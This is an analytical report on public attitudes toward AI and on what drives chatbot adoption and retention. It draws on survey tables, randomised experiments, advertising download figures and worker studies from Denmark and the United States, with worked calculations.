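|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 27% | 17% | 10% |
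| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Frequent users worry as much as non-users about jobs and privacy, and almost as many of them oppose new data centres in their area (60 percent, against 64 percent of non-users). Seeing AI help them, for example when they learn something, may make people more positive about it without easing their worries about things a chatbot can't show them. General enthusiasm or better knowledge of the news probably matters too. Few users have any direct experience of AI in medical research, yet the gap between users and non-users is almost as large there as it is over education.

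Pew Research Center offers a similar comparison for hearing about AI. In a February 2026 survey, it asked people how much they had heard or read about AI and how they expected it to affect society and them personally over the next 20 years.

| Heard or read about AI | Good for society | Bad for society | Not sure | Good for them | Bad for them | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 20% | 39% | 8% | 29% | 31% | 12% |
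| A little | 13% | 41% | 16% | 17% | 31% | 24% |

People who have heard a lot about AI are more likely to be positive about it than people who have heard a little, and less likely to be unsure. They are almost as likely to be negative, and equally likely to expect AI to be bad for them. Learning about AI may be turning uncertainty into optimism, but the groups also differ in other ways. Sixty percent of upper-income adults have heard a lot about AI, compared with 44 percent of lower-income adults, and upper-income adults are more positive in general.

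### Experiments that assigned people to use a chatbot

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) dealt with the selection effect by randomly choosing who would use ChatGPT. In July 2023 the pollster YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who already had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT on three tasks and told the other 537 to work without it. Participants improved an email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a difficult text. The best-performing tenth of each group earned a bonus. Everyone then answered the same questions about AI, their job and politics. The whole study took the median participant about 28 minutes.

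Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI and no more afraid for their jobs on average, contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions. People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to agree that people like them would benefit from AI and that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI is a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some of its uses. On average, the share who thought they would lose their job to a machine or to someone with better technical skills did not change.

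The results differed between men and women. Among women, 13 percent of those without ChatGPT and 7 percent of those with it feared losing their job to someone with better technical skills. Among men, the shares were 8 and 10 percent. Using ChatGPT also made men 10 percentage points more likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, but women only about 1 point more likely. The sample included too few women to rule out chance as the cause of this second difference, but if it is real, more use could widen the gap between men's and women's opinions of AI.

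These effects are much smaller than the difference between users and non-users in the United States, where Annenberg found that frequent users were 20 points more likely than non-users to expect a positive impact. The comparison is rough, because the countries and questions differ and one session is not the same as months of use. But if use adds 5 to 8 points, more than half of the 20-point difference would come from views people held before they started using AI.

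The experiment is a limited guide to public opinion as a whole because it excluded anyone who had never signed up for ChatGPT, which in 2023 was most people. Some participants still had little experience with it, since 23 percent had an account but never used it and only 30 percent used it weekly. Haslberger and colleagues expected a larger effect on complete beginners because of the novelty, but someone who has deliberately avoided chatbots might react differently. The researchers also chose tasks that show off what a chatbot can do. They measured opinions within minutes, so the effect may have faded by the following week.

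Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, tested whether trying a chatbot changes how people feel about other kinds of AI. In April 2023, some of their 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and the others had none. Those who chatted came to fear the chatbot less and enjoy it more, and they became more critical and realistic about its abilities. Their fear of AI in medicine also fell, but their fear of more abstract or speculative uses did not, and their hope about what AI could do for society stayed the same.

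Haslberger and colleagues found that using AI improved people's general opinion of it, while Schmidt and colleagues found that use changed little beyond people's opinion of the chatbot itself. The two results may not conflict, because the second study was much smaller. If its groups had about 110 people each, and half of each group agreed with a statement, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 13 points between them, so the study could easily miss an 8-point effect like the one in the British study. Schmidt and colleagues' result rules out a large increase in hope after one conversation, but not a modest one.

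Both experiments used chatbots from 2023, which were far less capable than today's. People might like a more capable tool better, or they might worry more after seeing how much of their work it can do. In 2023, Haslberger and colleagues' participants mostly found ChatGPT useful without becoming more worried about their jobs. Annenberg ran surveys in 2026 but didn't assign participants to use AI, so the results can't show whether this is still true.

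### Working under an algorithm, and reading about AI

People can experience AI directly without choosing to use it, for example when software screens their job application. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) briefly describes an experiment by political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, who tested whether having an algorithm as a boss, or reading what experts think about AI, changes people's views on letting algorithms make government decisions.

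In February 2023, researchers surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They asked how much the workers supported using algorithms instead of officials to decide matters such as where to send police patrols, who gets parole and who receives food stamps. They then offered two further jobs, a dull one for $1 and a more flattering one for $3, described as suited to people who could see the bigger picture. Three days later, each worker learned which job they had got and who had chosen them. The researchers told half that an algorithm had decided, and half that a named member of staff, such as "Danielle", had. In fact, the researchers had assigned the decisions at random.

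All the workers then did the same task, whatever its title and pay. They read eight comments by experts and rated how positive or negative each one was. Some workers read mostly positive comments about AI, others read mostly negative ones, and the rest read comments about fashion trends. Four to seven days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked the workers to fill in a survey that repeated the questions about government. About 1,500 people completed all three stages.

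Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to people's views on AI in government. The estimated effect was between 0.001 and 0.010 points on the researchers' scale, too small to distinguish from zero, whether the algorithm had given the worker the better job or the worse one. Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with the decision and put less effort into the task. Some complained that an algorithm could not know them, and one wrote that algorithms sometimes have bugs. But workers didn't seem to connect this experience with how the government should allocate food stamps.

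Reading the positive comments raised support for using AI in government by about 0.044 points compared with reading about fashion, more than four times the largest estimate for the algorithmic boss. Negative comments, such as one about algorithms discriminating by race, reduced support. The effects were still there several days later, even among people whose earlier views pointed the other way. People sceptical of AI, for example, became more supportive after reading that it might judge cases more consistently than tired officials.

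The experiment is close to the ideal four-group design, since it randomly varied both what people experienced and what they read. But the workers only received a decision from the algorithm and could not ask it for help, so the result does not contradict Haslberger and colleagues' finding that people who used ChatGPT became more positive. Also, having an algorithm hand out a $3 job provides little evidence about parole decisions, while the experts' comments dealt with fairness and consistency, which matter directly to those decisions. Information may have had an advantage because it was more relevant to the question.

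It may also have had an advantage because people knew so little. Only 15 percent of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT in February 2023. Three years later, Pew Research Center found that 96 percent of American adults had heard at least a little about AI and 48 percent had heard a lot. People who have already read a lot about AI will probably change their minds less after reading eight more comments.

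Other information experiments had mixed results, according to a review by Haslberger and colleagues. In Spain, a group led by Aina Gallego told people about the risks of new technology, which made them more likely to support slowing technological change but no more likely to support compensation for workers. Zhang told people how automation threatened jobs, which changed what they believed about automation but not what they wanted the government to do. Information seems to affect opinions most when it is about the same thing as the question.

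Most people are more likely to read news about an AI advance than to rate expert comments. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) tested the effect of such reading on 1,491 Americans from a probability sample in March and April 2024. Half read three short texts about AI, covering language models like GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer from images, and chatbots like Replika that people treat as romantic partners. The other half read about scientific advances in language, medicine and dating that did not involve AI. The researchers then compared how much the two groups trusted the advances.

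People trusted the AI advances less in all three areas, with the smallest difference in medicine and the largest in dating. Nikolova and Angrisani had thought people might distrust AI most in medicine, where mistakes can kill, but the result suggests that readers cared less about the risks than about whether AI seemed to belong there. Of the factors the researchers measured, the one that explained the largest share of the difference in trust was readers' excitement in medicine, their fear in language, and in dating, how much they thought society would benefit. The researchers did not assign these feelings at random, so they can't be sure that the feelings came before the distrust.

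The experiment does not show that news about AI makes people trust AI less than they did before, because it had no comparison group that read nothing. The two halves also read about different inventions, so readers might distrust Replika because of what it does rather than because it uses AI. The experiment suggests that a company announcing an AI breakthrough starts at a disadvantage. None of these experiments tested hype, since the texts came from experts and established news outlets, and exaggerated claims might affect people differently.

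### Before and after ChatGPT

Researchers can study how a whole country reacts to news about AI by surveying people before and after a major event. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, happened to have surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022, ten months before the launch of ChatGPT. They repeated the survey with 1,488 people in July and August 2023. The survey company used quotas to match both samples to the Swiss population by age, gender and language region.

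The survey described seven situations in which AI might help make a decision, and asked whether using it would be acceptable and how much control a human should keep. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and the share wanting humans to decide without any AI rose from 18 to 26 percent. Acceptance fell clearly in four of the seven situations. The differences by gender, education and language region also grew. Both surveys gave people the same definition of AI before asking about it, so a change of definition can't explain the results.

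ChatGPT may have made the Swiss less willing to accept AI, but the study can't show whether people changed their minds because they used it, because they read about it, or for another reason. Over the same 17 months, AI's share of Swiss news coverage roughly tripled, parliament discussed AI far more often, and many people tried a chatbot for the first time. The 7-point rise in "not acceptable at all" could, for example, come from news that added 10 points and use that took away 3, or equally from use that added 7 points and news that had no effect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need an otherwise identical population that had never heard of ChatGPT.

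Researchers can narrow down the possibilities with other evidence. The 14-point rise in American concern that Park reported happened at about the same time, which makes a purely Swiss cause less likely. Only about 18 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT in 2023, so for use of ChatGPT alone to explain the rise, it would have had to make each of those users 78 points more likely to be concerned:

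14 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 78

No experiment has found an effect anywhere near that size, and the British experiment found that using ChatGPT made people more positive. Most of the fall in American opinion in 2023 must therefore have come from people who had not used ChatGPT, most likely because of what they had heard about AI. Some may have heard hype about AI taking every job, and others may have read accurate reports about cheating and false answers, but the surveys can't distinguish between the two.

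### Why people are more worried about society than about themselves

The gap between how people rate AI's effect on themselves and its effect on society may have something to do with whether their opinions come from using AI or hearing about it. In Pew Research Center's February survey, the net rating (the positive share minus the negative share) was −8 for AI's effect on people themselves and −24 for its effect on society, a gap of 16 points. Almost every group has a gap. Upper-income adults rate AI at +10 for themselves and −10 for society, adults under 30 at −17 and −34, and people aged 65 and over at −11 and −20.

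Several explanations for why people rate AI higher for themselves than for the country are much older than chatbots. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein described unrealistic optimism, people's tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that harmful influences affect others more than themselves. People may also judge their own lives by experience and society by the news. If so, people whose own chatbot works well while the news is full of layoffs would rate AI higher for themselves.

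The gap can exist without anyone being mistaken. If AI were certain to eliminate three in ten jobs and everyone knew which ones, all workers would correctly expect AI to be bad for the workforce, and seven in ten would correctly expect to keep their own jobs. A survey would find a large gap between the two answers.

In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026), an economist at the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, tried to find out which explanation is right by comparing workers who interacted with AI at least several times a day with workers who did so less often. Among 5,145 workers in Pew's December 2022 survey, 71 percent expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but only 40 percent expected one on themselves. Ford measured how strongly the two answers were related. If experience makes the danger feel real, the relationship should be stronger among frequent users.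 If frequent users reassure themselves that AI can't do their job, it should be weaker. If people are optimistic about themselves by nature, use should make no difference.

People who expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general were more likely than others to expect one for themselves. The gap was about 40 percentage points among less frequent users and about 50 among frequent users. This difference between the two groups of users remained after Ford adjusted for workers' industry, age, income and education, and he concluded that familiarity makes AI's risks feel more personal.

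The data don't fully support this conclusion. In this question, Pew asked only whether the impact would be major, minor or nonexistent, not whether it would be good or bad. Ford treats a major impact as a concern, but a worker who expects AI to make her job much easier would give the same answer as one who expects to be fired. Frequent users may simply expect AI to change their own work more, which would be a sensible conclusion to draw from using it. The survey also took place about two weeks after ChatGPT launched, when frequent interaction with AI would mostly have meant things like recommendations and voice assistants.

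In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people more directly how worried they were that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours. Among those who were working, about 46 percent of non-users, 38 percent of light users and 42 percent of frequent users were worried, so worry did not rise steadily with use. Haslberger and colleagues' experiment also found no change in people's fears for their jobs on average. Using AI is therefore unlikely to make people much more worried about their own work, and Ford's result probably reflects users expecting more change.

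In the British experiment, using ChatGPT made participants more optimistic about AI's effects on people like themselves and about AI in general, but it also made them more supportive of government-funded training and moved them slightly to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues think that participants expected to benefit personally but realised that others might lose out. If so, the gap between people's personal and societal views of AI might remain after they use it, because they can like AI more and still want protection for those it harms.

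### Will familiarity win the public over?

Technology companies and some researchers expect people to accept AI once they get used to it. The evidence for this comes mainly from the British experiment and from frequent users' better opinions of AI. But even if using AI improves people's opinions of it, the improvement might not appear in national surveys, because it would affect only new users, while news reaches everyone.

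An example with invented numbers makes this clearer. Suppose that using a chatbot makes a person 10 points more favourable toward AI on a 100-point scale, and that the share of adults who use one rises from 33 to 49 percent. The 16 percent of adults who are new users each gain 10 points, and nobody else changes, so the public average rises by

0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points

Now suppose that bad news in the same period makes everyone, users and non-users alike, 8 points less favourable. The average changes by

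1.6 − 8 = −6.4 points

Trying AI can make people like it more even if the public comes to like it less as use spreads. For example, if bad news lowers opinion by 8 points across the public and 16% of people are new users, each new user would have to gain 50 points from using AI to offset the drop (8 ÷ 0.16 = 50). If they gained less, they would still be more favourable than they would otherwise have been, but average opinion would fall.

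The rise from 33 to 49 percent is Pew's figure for American chatbot use between 2024 and 2026, but the 10-point effect was invented. With the 5 to 8 points that Haslberger and colleagues found, average opinion would improve by only 0.8 to 1.3 points. That is less than the 1.6-point margin of error in Pew's February survey, so chatbots could have been improving opinion at this rate for two years without any survey detecting it. Even if every remaining non-user started using a chatbot, the average would rise by just 3 to 4 points, assuming the effect lasted and was the same for them.

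The calculation leaves out the effects of long-term use and word of mouth. Months of use may change a person's opinion more than one short session. Users also talk to friends and family, and someone whose sister uses a chatbot to run her business may become more positive without trying one. But users who have a bad experience talk too, and Annenberg's surveys suggest that some people stop using AI. Neither effect has a reliable estimate, so the total effect of use could be several times larger than calculated, or close to zero.

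The example also assumes that news affects users and non-users equally. If experience with AI made people harder to alarm, the countries and age groups that use it most should have held steady while others became more worried. But American adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people do, and their opinion of AI fell furthest in the past year. Worries about finding work may have outweighed what they learned from the tools, though.

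Positive information may change opinion more than use does, because it can reach everyone at once. A report that made every adult one point more favourable would raise the average as much as a 6-point gain among the new users. Margalit and Raviv's result suggests that people will listen to both good and bad news, at least when they don't yet know much about the subject. But Nikolova and Angrisani's readers were slower to trust good news when it was about AI.

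The people who don't yet use chatbots may also be the hardest to win over. About seven in ten of them told Pew Research Center that they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months, and 40 percent said they were not at all likely to, even though ChatGPT has been available for free for three years. The participants in the British experiment had at least created an account, so their gain of 5 to 8 points is probably a better guide to how trying AI affects curious people than to how it would affect people who had refused it until an employer or a search engine forced it on them.

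## What leads people to try an AI tool and keep using it?

People may first try an AI tool because they saw an advertisement, heard about it from a friend or the news, have an employer who wants them to, or found it in a product they already had. It is hard to know which of these led any one person to try a tool, since someone can see the advertisement, hear a colleague praise the tool and get an email from the boss in the same week. Figures from around the time of a dated event, such as an advertising campaign, give a rough idea of each route's effect, but they need careful reading because downloading an app, trying it and using it every week are different things.

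### Advertising

Sixteen technology companies planned national advertisements for the Super Bowl, the American football final, on 8 February 2026, according to Axios' *AI, super drugs and smart glasses* (2026). One was Anthropic, a first-time Super Bowl advertiser that makes the chatbot Claude. Its advertisements mocked OpenAI for putting advertising into ChatGPT and promised that Claude would have none.

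Claude's downloads then rose steeply. Ariel (2026), in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, gives estimates from Appfigures, a company that tracks app stores.

| Time | Estimated Claude downloads per day |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | 63,000 |
| Early February, when Anthropic was teasing the advertisement online | 116,000 |
| 8 February, the day of the game | more than 170,000 |
| 17 February, the peak | 225,000 |

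Claude's downloads grew by 211 percent between mid-January and the week of the game, while ChatGPT's fell by 2 percent, Gemini's by 12 percent and Grok's by 15 percent, so a general surge of interest in AI can't explain the rise. Claude also started from a low level. ChatGPT had 56 million downloads in January, or about 1.8 million a day, and Claude's gain on the day of the game was about 6 percent of that daily figure.

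The advertisement probably caused only part of the gain. Downloads had nearly doubled before it aired, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in the week before the game. Comparing downloads over just a few days leaves less time for other things to change. ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT* cites Appfigures estimates of 37,400 downloads a day in the three days before the game and 49,200 from Sunday to Tuesday, a rise of 32 percent. These numbers are far below Ariel's, perhaps because they cover only the United States. The extra 11,800 a day add up to about 35,000 downloads over the three days. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad* reports that about 125 million Americans watched the game, so there was roughly one extra download for every 3,500 viewers.

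Use rose less than downloads did. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%* reports an estimate by the bank BNP Paribas that Claude's daily users increased by 11 percent after the game. ChatGPT and Gemini, whose makers also advertised, gained 2.7 and 1.4 percent.

These figures don't show whether the new Claude users had used a chatbot before. A promise of no advertising matters most to people who already use ChatGPT and have seen ads there or expect to. Fortune (2026) had reported a few days earlier, citing the app-tracking firm Apptopia, that one in five AI users uses more than one AI app. The campaign may therefore have persuaded far more people to add or switch tools than to try AI for the first time.

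### Word of mouth, news and viral features

ChatGPT spread widely before OpenAI advertised it on television. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and by February 2024, 23 percent of American adults had used it, according to Pew Research Center. OpenAI's first television commercial aired at the Super Bowl in February 2025.

Rogers's formula gives a way to check whether this looks like word of mouth. Pew's figure for ChatGPT was 18 percent in July 2023, 23 percent in February 2024 and 34 percent in late February 2025. Dividing the gain in each period by *p* × (1 − *p*), and then by the number of months, gives *r*, the strength of word of mouth:

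July 2023 to February 2024: 0.05 ÷ (0.18 × 0.82) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.05 per month

February 2024 to February 2025: 0.11 ÷ (0.23 × 0.77) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.05 per month

Growth sped up in the second period by about as much as expected if each user kept persuading others at the same rate. This fits word of mouth, but press coverage would produce the same curve, since journalists also write more about a tool as more people use it. Given the surveys' margins of error, *r* may also have changed somewhat.

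Features that people can show to others may spread in a similar way. In 2025 Google released image generators nicknamed Nano Banana, and pictures made with them circulated widely. a16z (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, called these models a big driver of Gemini's growth. Gemini's desktop users were growing 155 percent a year at the time, compared with 23 percent for ChatGPT. But Gemini started with fewer users, which makes a high percentage easier to reach, and Google could also promote it in its other products.

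Claude's downloads peaked nine days after the Super Bowl advertisement. Ariel attributes the late peak to word of mouth and press coverage. If that is right, much of an advertisement's effect comes from people talking about it afterwards.

### AI built into other products

The quickest way to expose people to AI is to add it to products they already use. Google began showing AI summaries above its search results to American users in May 2024. In Pew's February 2026 survey, more adults read such summaries (60 percent) than used chatbots (49 percent). The summaries appear after an ordinary search, so people don't have to find a chatbot and think of something to ask it.

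Building an AI tool into existing software increases its use much less when people have to start the tool themselves. Microsoft has put its assistant Copilot into Windows and its office programs, and Meta has put Meta AI into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Yet in the same Pew survey, only 17 percent of adults said they used Copilot and 14 percent Meta AI, compared with 44 percent for ChatGPT. Some people may use these assistants without knowing their names, so the true shares could be higher, but most people who have easy access to one still seem not to use it.

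It isn't clear how often reading AI summaries in search results leads people to try chatbots. Someone who finds the summaries useful might go on to try Gemini, or might see no need to because the search page has already answered their question.

### Telling workers that ChatGPT saves time

If people use a tool because they believe it is useful, as in Davis's model, then giving workers good evidence that ChatGPT saves time should lead more of them to use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) tested this in Denmark in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*.

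The two economists worked with Statistics Denmark, which can write to every Dane through an official digital mailbox. Between November 2023 and January 2024 they invited 100,000 people in 11 occupations whose work ChatGPT might speed up, including teachers, journalists, accountants, office clerks, lawyers and software developers. About 18,000 completed the survey. The researchers linked the answers to official records and found that respondents resembled their occupations as a whole in age, sex, experience, earnings and wealth, which makes it less likely that the low response rate distorted the results.

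In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 41 percent of workers had used ChatGPT for work, ranging from 12 percent of financial advisors to 65 percent of marketing professionals. The researchers listed six typical tasks for each occupation and asked whether ChatGPT could halve the time each one takes. On average, workers thought it could for about a third of their tasks. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group what experts had concluded about time savings on those tasks, and surveyed everyone again two weeks later.

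The information changed workers' beliefs for at least two weeks, but it had little effect on whether they planned to use ChatGPT and no detectable effect on whether they did.

Workers' own beliefs about ChatGPT were also only weakly related to their plans to use it. About 23 percent of those who thought it could halve the time a task takes planned to use it for that task within two weeks. Past use mattered much more. Among workers who expected large time savings, 36 percent of those who had used ChatGPT before planned to use it, compared with 3 percent of those who had never tried it.

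The experiment rules out a large effect of information on use, but it could have missed a small one. Workers were about three times as likely to plan to use ChatGPT for tasks with large expected savings as for tasks with small ones, or about 23 percent against 7. Suppose the experts' ratings had persuaded workers to move one task in ten from the small group to the large one (an invented figure), and that they then behaved like people who had believed it all along. Planned use would rise by

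0.10 × (23 − 7) = 1.6 points

Even if all 18,000 people had answered the follow-up, split evenly between the two groups, chance alone could have produced a difference of about 1.3 points. So beliefs may matter a little, but changing them is a weak way to change behaviour.

### What stopped the Danish workers

Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers why they did not plan to use ChatGPT despite seeing large time savings. Forty-two percent said they needed training, and 36 percent said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9 percent mentioned fear of losing their job or of becoming dependent on the technology.

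The obstacles varied by occupation. Employers' rules most often stopped people who handle sensitive information, such as financial advisors and lawyers. Teachers tended to say they needed training. Some journalists and teachers resisted ChatGPT because it would make their work less enjoyable. Customer service staff were unusual in avoiding it because they feared being replaced or becoming dependent on it. Among workers who expected large savings, 82 percent of financial advisors faced some obstacle, compared with 35 percent of software developers.

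Typing a question into a chatbot seems to need no training, and Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that some workers who said they needed it were just reluctant to try the tool. Workers who had already used ChatGPT mentioned training less often. Still, 13 percent of those who had used it and thought it could halve their time said they needed training before using it at work. They may know how to ask a question but not which client details they are allowed to paste in or how to check the reply.

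Obstacles also help explain why fewer women used ChatGPT at the time. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used it for work, and 12 points less likely than male colleagues doing similar tasks in the same workplace. Women expected about the same time savings as men, and the experts' ratings changed their views more than men's, but women more often said they needed training. Since then, the gap in overall use has closed in the United States. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) similarly reports from company records that people with typically feminine first names made up about half of users in 2025 and a growing share in early 2026.

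### Letting people try it

Hands-on experience had a larger effect than information in an American experiment. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants, managers and grant writers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, and could earn a bonus for quality. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and received some guidance on using it. The others signed up for Overleaf, an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for a tool.

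Eighty percent of the people given access to ChatGPT used it on the second task. They finished 40 percent faster on average, and professionals who did not know who had used ChatGPT gave their work higher marks.

Noy and Zhang then asked both groups whether they had used ChatGPT in their real jobs in the past week.

| Used ChatGPT at work in the past week | ChatGPT group | Overleaf group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
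| Two weeks later | 34% | 18% | 16 points |
| Two months later | 42% | 27% | 15 points |

A single session with ChatGPT made people much more likely to use it weeks later. Use also rose by about 8 or 9 points in both groups between the two surveys, as ChatGPT became better known, so the group that tried it in the experiment stayed ahead.

Not everyone in the ChatGPT group used it on the task, and some people in the other group used it anyway. The difference in use during the experiment was at least 60 points, so the effect of the trial on a person who would not otherwise have had one is at most about

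16 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 27 points

The experiment led some people to try ChatGPT, and roughly one in four of them became weekly users at work as a result. The rest either didn't use it at work or would have done so anyway.

Several differences could explain why Noy and Zhang's experiment changed behaviour and Humlum and Vestergaard's didn't. The Americans got an account, some guidance and a financial incentive to practise, which met the need for training that so many Danes mentioned. They saw the time savings on their own work, while the Danes read a rating. The Americans also came from Prolific, an opt-in panel whose members may be quicker to take up new software. In early 2023, 30 percent of them had never heard of ChatGPT, whereas almost every Danish worker knew of it by the end of that year, so an introduction to the tool could have had more effect on the Americans.

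The experiment also used tasks that suited ChatGPT. People who used it in their real jobs rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.4 from users during the experiment. A third of those who didn't use it at work said it was not useful there, mostly because it had no information about their customers or products. Another third didn't know about it or had no account, and the rest could not use it because of workplace rules or because it was often unavailable during the day.

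### A push from the employer

By late 2024, many employers had gone from restricting chatbots to promoting them. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a second survey of the same 11 Danish occupations, with answers from 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces. Forty-three percent said their employer encouraged chatbot use, 21 percent said it was allowed, and about 6 percent said it was banned.

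Workers used chatbots much more where employers promoted them. The researchers compared workers of similar age, sex and experience within each occupation.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use rose even more steeply, from 7 percent where the employer did nothing to 18 percent with encouragement alone and 28 percent with all three. Encouragement was associated with more use than a company chatbot was, perhaps because ChatGPT was free and workers mainly lacked permission.

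A firm may encourage AI because its staff already use it, in which case the policy would be a result of use and not its cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar results after adjusting for the firm's age, size and productivity and for workers' detailed tasks. These firm characteristics explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so many otherwise similar firms had chosen different policies. But the researchers could not measure some factors, such as how keen the staff were. The best supporting evidence comes from an experiment by Dillon and colleagues, which Humlum and Vestergaard cite. It offered Microsoft Copilot to randomly chosen workers, and a worker's firm was a key factor in whether they used it.

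Most users said chatbots saved them time. In workplaces that did all three, 19 percent reported saving more than an hour on the days they used one. But an earlier version of the same study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average saving at 2.8 percent of working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Workers whose employers offered training without encouraging use were less likely than others to report any saving, possibly because the training was mainly about avoiding mistakes.

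Using chatbots did not raise pay. Users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9 percent if their employer encouraged use and 4 percent if it didn't, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, according to monthly tax records. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how earnings and hours changed in both groups after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and found no difference. Their estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent after two years. Even daily users and people who reported large time savings earned no more than they would have otherwise. When asked, 98 percent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

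Chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, often IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers'. They were too few to change average earnings, and chatbots don't account for all of the extra growth, because people often change occupation for better pay. Most workers gained only some saved time from using a chatbot, so higher pay can't be what keeps them using it. Among users, 85 percent said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work.

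### Who keeps using it

Many people who try an AI tool soon stop. Blacker (2026), who analyses app data at Apptopia, estimates that half of casual AI users drop out each month. About a quarter of those who have dropped out come back each month, mostly to occasional use.

These two rates can keep the number of users steady even though individuals come and go all the time. The number leaving equals the number returning when

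0.50 × casual users = 0.25 × lapsed users

so that there are two lapsed users for every casual one. Apptopia's totals point the same way. At the end of the period it studied, in spring 2026, 35 percent of the people it tracked were using AI and 40 percent never had, which leaves 25 percent who had used it and stopped. About four in ten of those who had ever used AI weren't currently doing so. Some of them may have been using a chatbot on a work computer, which app data would miss.

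People who stop using an AI tool aren't necessarily disappointed. Someone may use a chatbot to plan a wedding and have no reason to open it again until the next big event. Work produces the same kinds of tasks every week, and the Danish workers in 2023 were more likely than casual app users to keep using ChatGPT. Forty-one percent had used it for work at some point, and 29 percent had done so in the past two weeks, or about seven in ten of those who had tried it.

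Retention also differs widely between tools. In an early comparison, *Generative AI Apps Struggle With Retention and Engagement* reported that 56 percent of people who installed ChatGPT still had it a month later. The median was 42 percent for generative AI apps and 63 percent for popular entertainment, gaming, social media and education apps. Paying customers stay much longer. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*, based on credit card records, found that 74 percent of ChatGPT's paying customers were still paying after nine months, while most AI tools kept only 20 to 40 percent. a16z puts twelve-month retention at 68 percent for ChatGPT and 57 percent for Gemini.

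Most of the difference in use between paying and free users is probably a selection effect, although a monthly fee may also make people use a tool more. People usually pay after the free version has proved useful, and by then those who were going to give up have already left. This fits Bhattacherjee's finding that people continue with a service when they find it useful after trying it. A campaign that brings in many merely curious people should lower a tool's retention even if the tool hasn't changed.

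### Why half of American adults don't use chatbots

Pew asked the 51 percent of adults who do not use chatbots about five possible reasons. The results are in Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
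| Don't trust chatbots to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Lack of interest was the most common reason for not using AI, but it is only a partial explanation, since people who distrust a chatbot's answers have good reason not to be interested. Concerns about privacy and accuracy are more informative. Advertising or a recommendation can make people curious, but it can do little to persuade someone who believes the company will misuse what they type.

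People could choose only from the reasons Pew listed, which did not include objections to AI companies or to AI's effects on jobs and the environment. In *Taking no seriously*, Kaye (2026) surveyed 100 American non-users for Inflection AI, a chatbot maker. The non-users disliked and distrusted both the technology and the companies behind it, and Kaye concluded that most were not waiting to be persuaded. The sample is too small for exact percentages, but Inflection AI has little to gain from that conclusion.

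The Danish workers gave different reasons because Humlum and Vestergaard asked a different question, and asked it only of workers who already believed that ChatGPT would save them a lot of time. This left out most of the uninterested and distrustful. People mostly need training and permission if they already want to use AI, and a reason to use it if they don't.

Only 5 percent of the non-users Pew surveyed thought it very or extremely likely that they would use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and another 16 percent thought it somewhat likely. If both groups started and no current users stopped, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from 49 to about 60 percent. If only the first group started, it would rise to about 52 percent.

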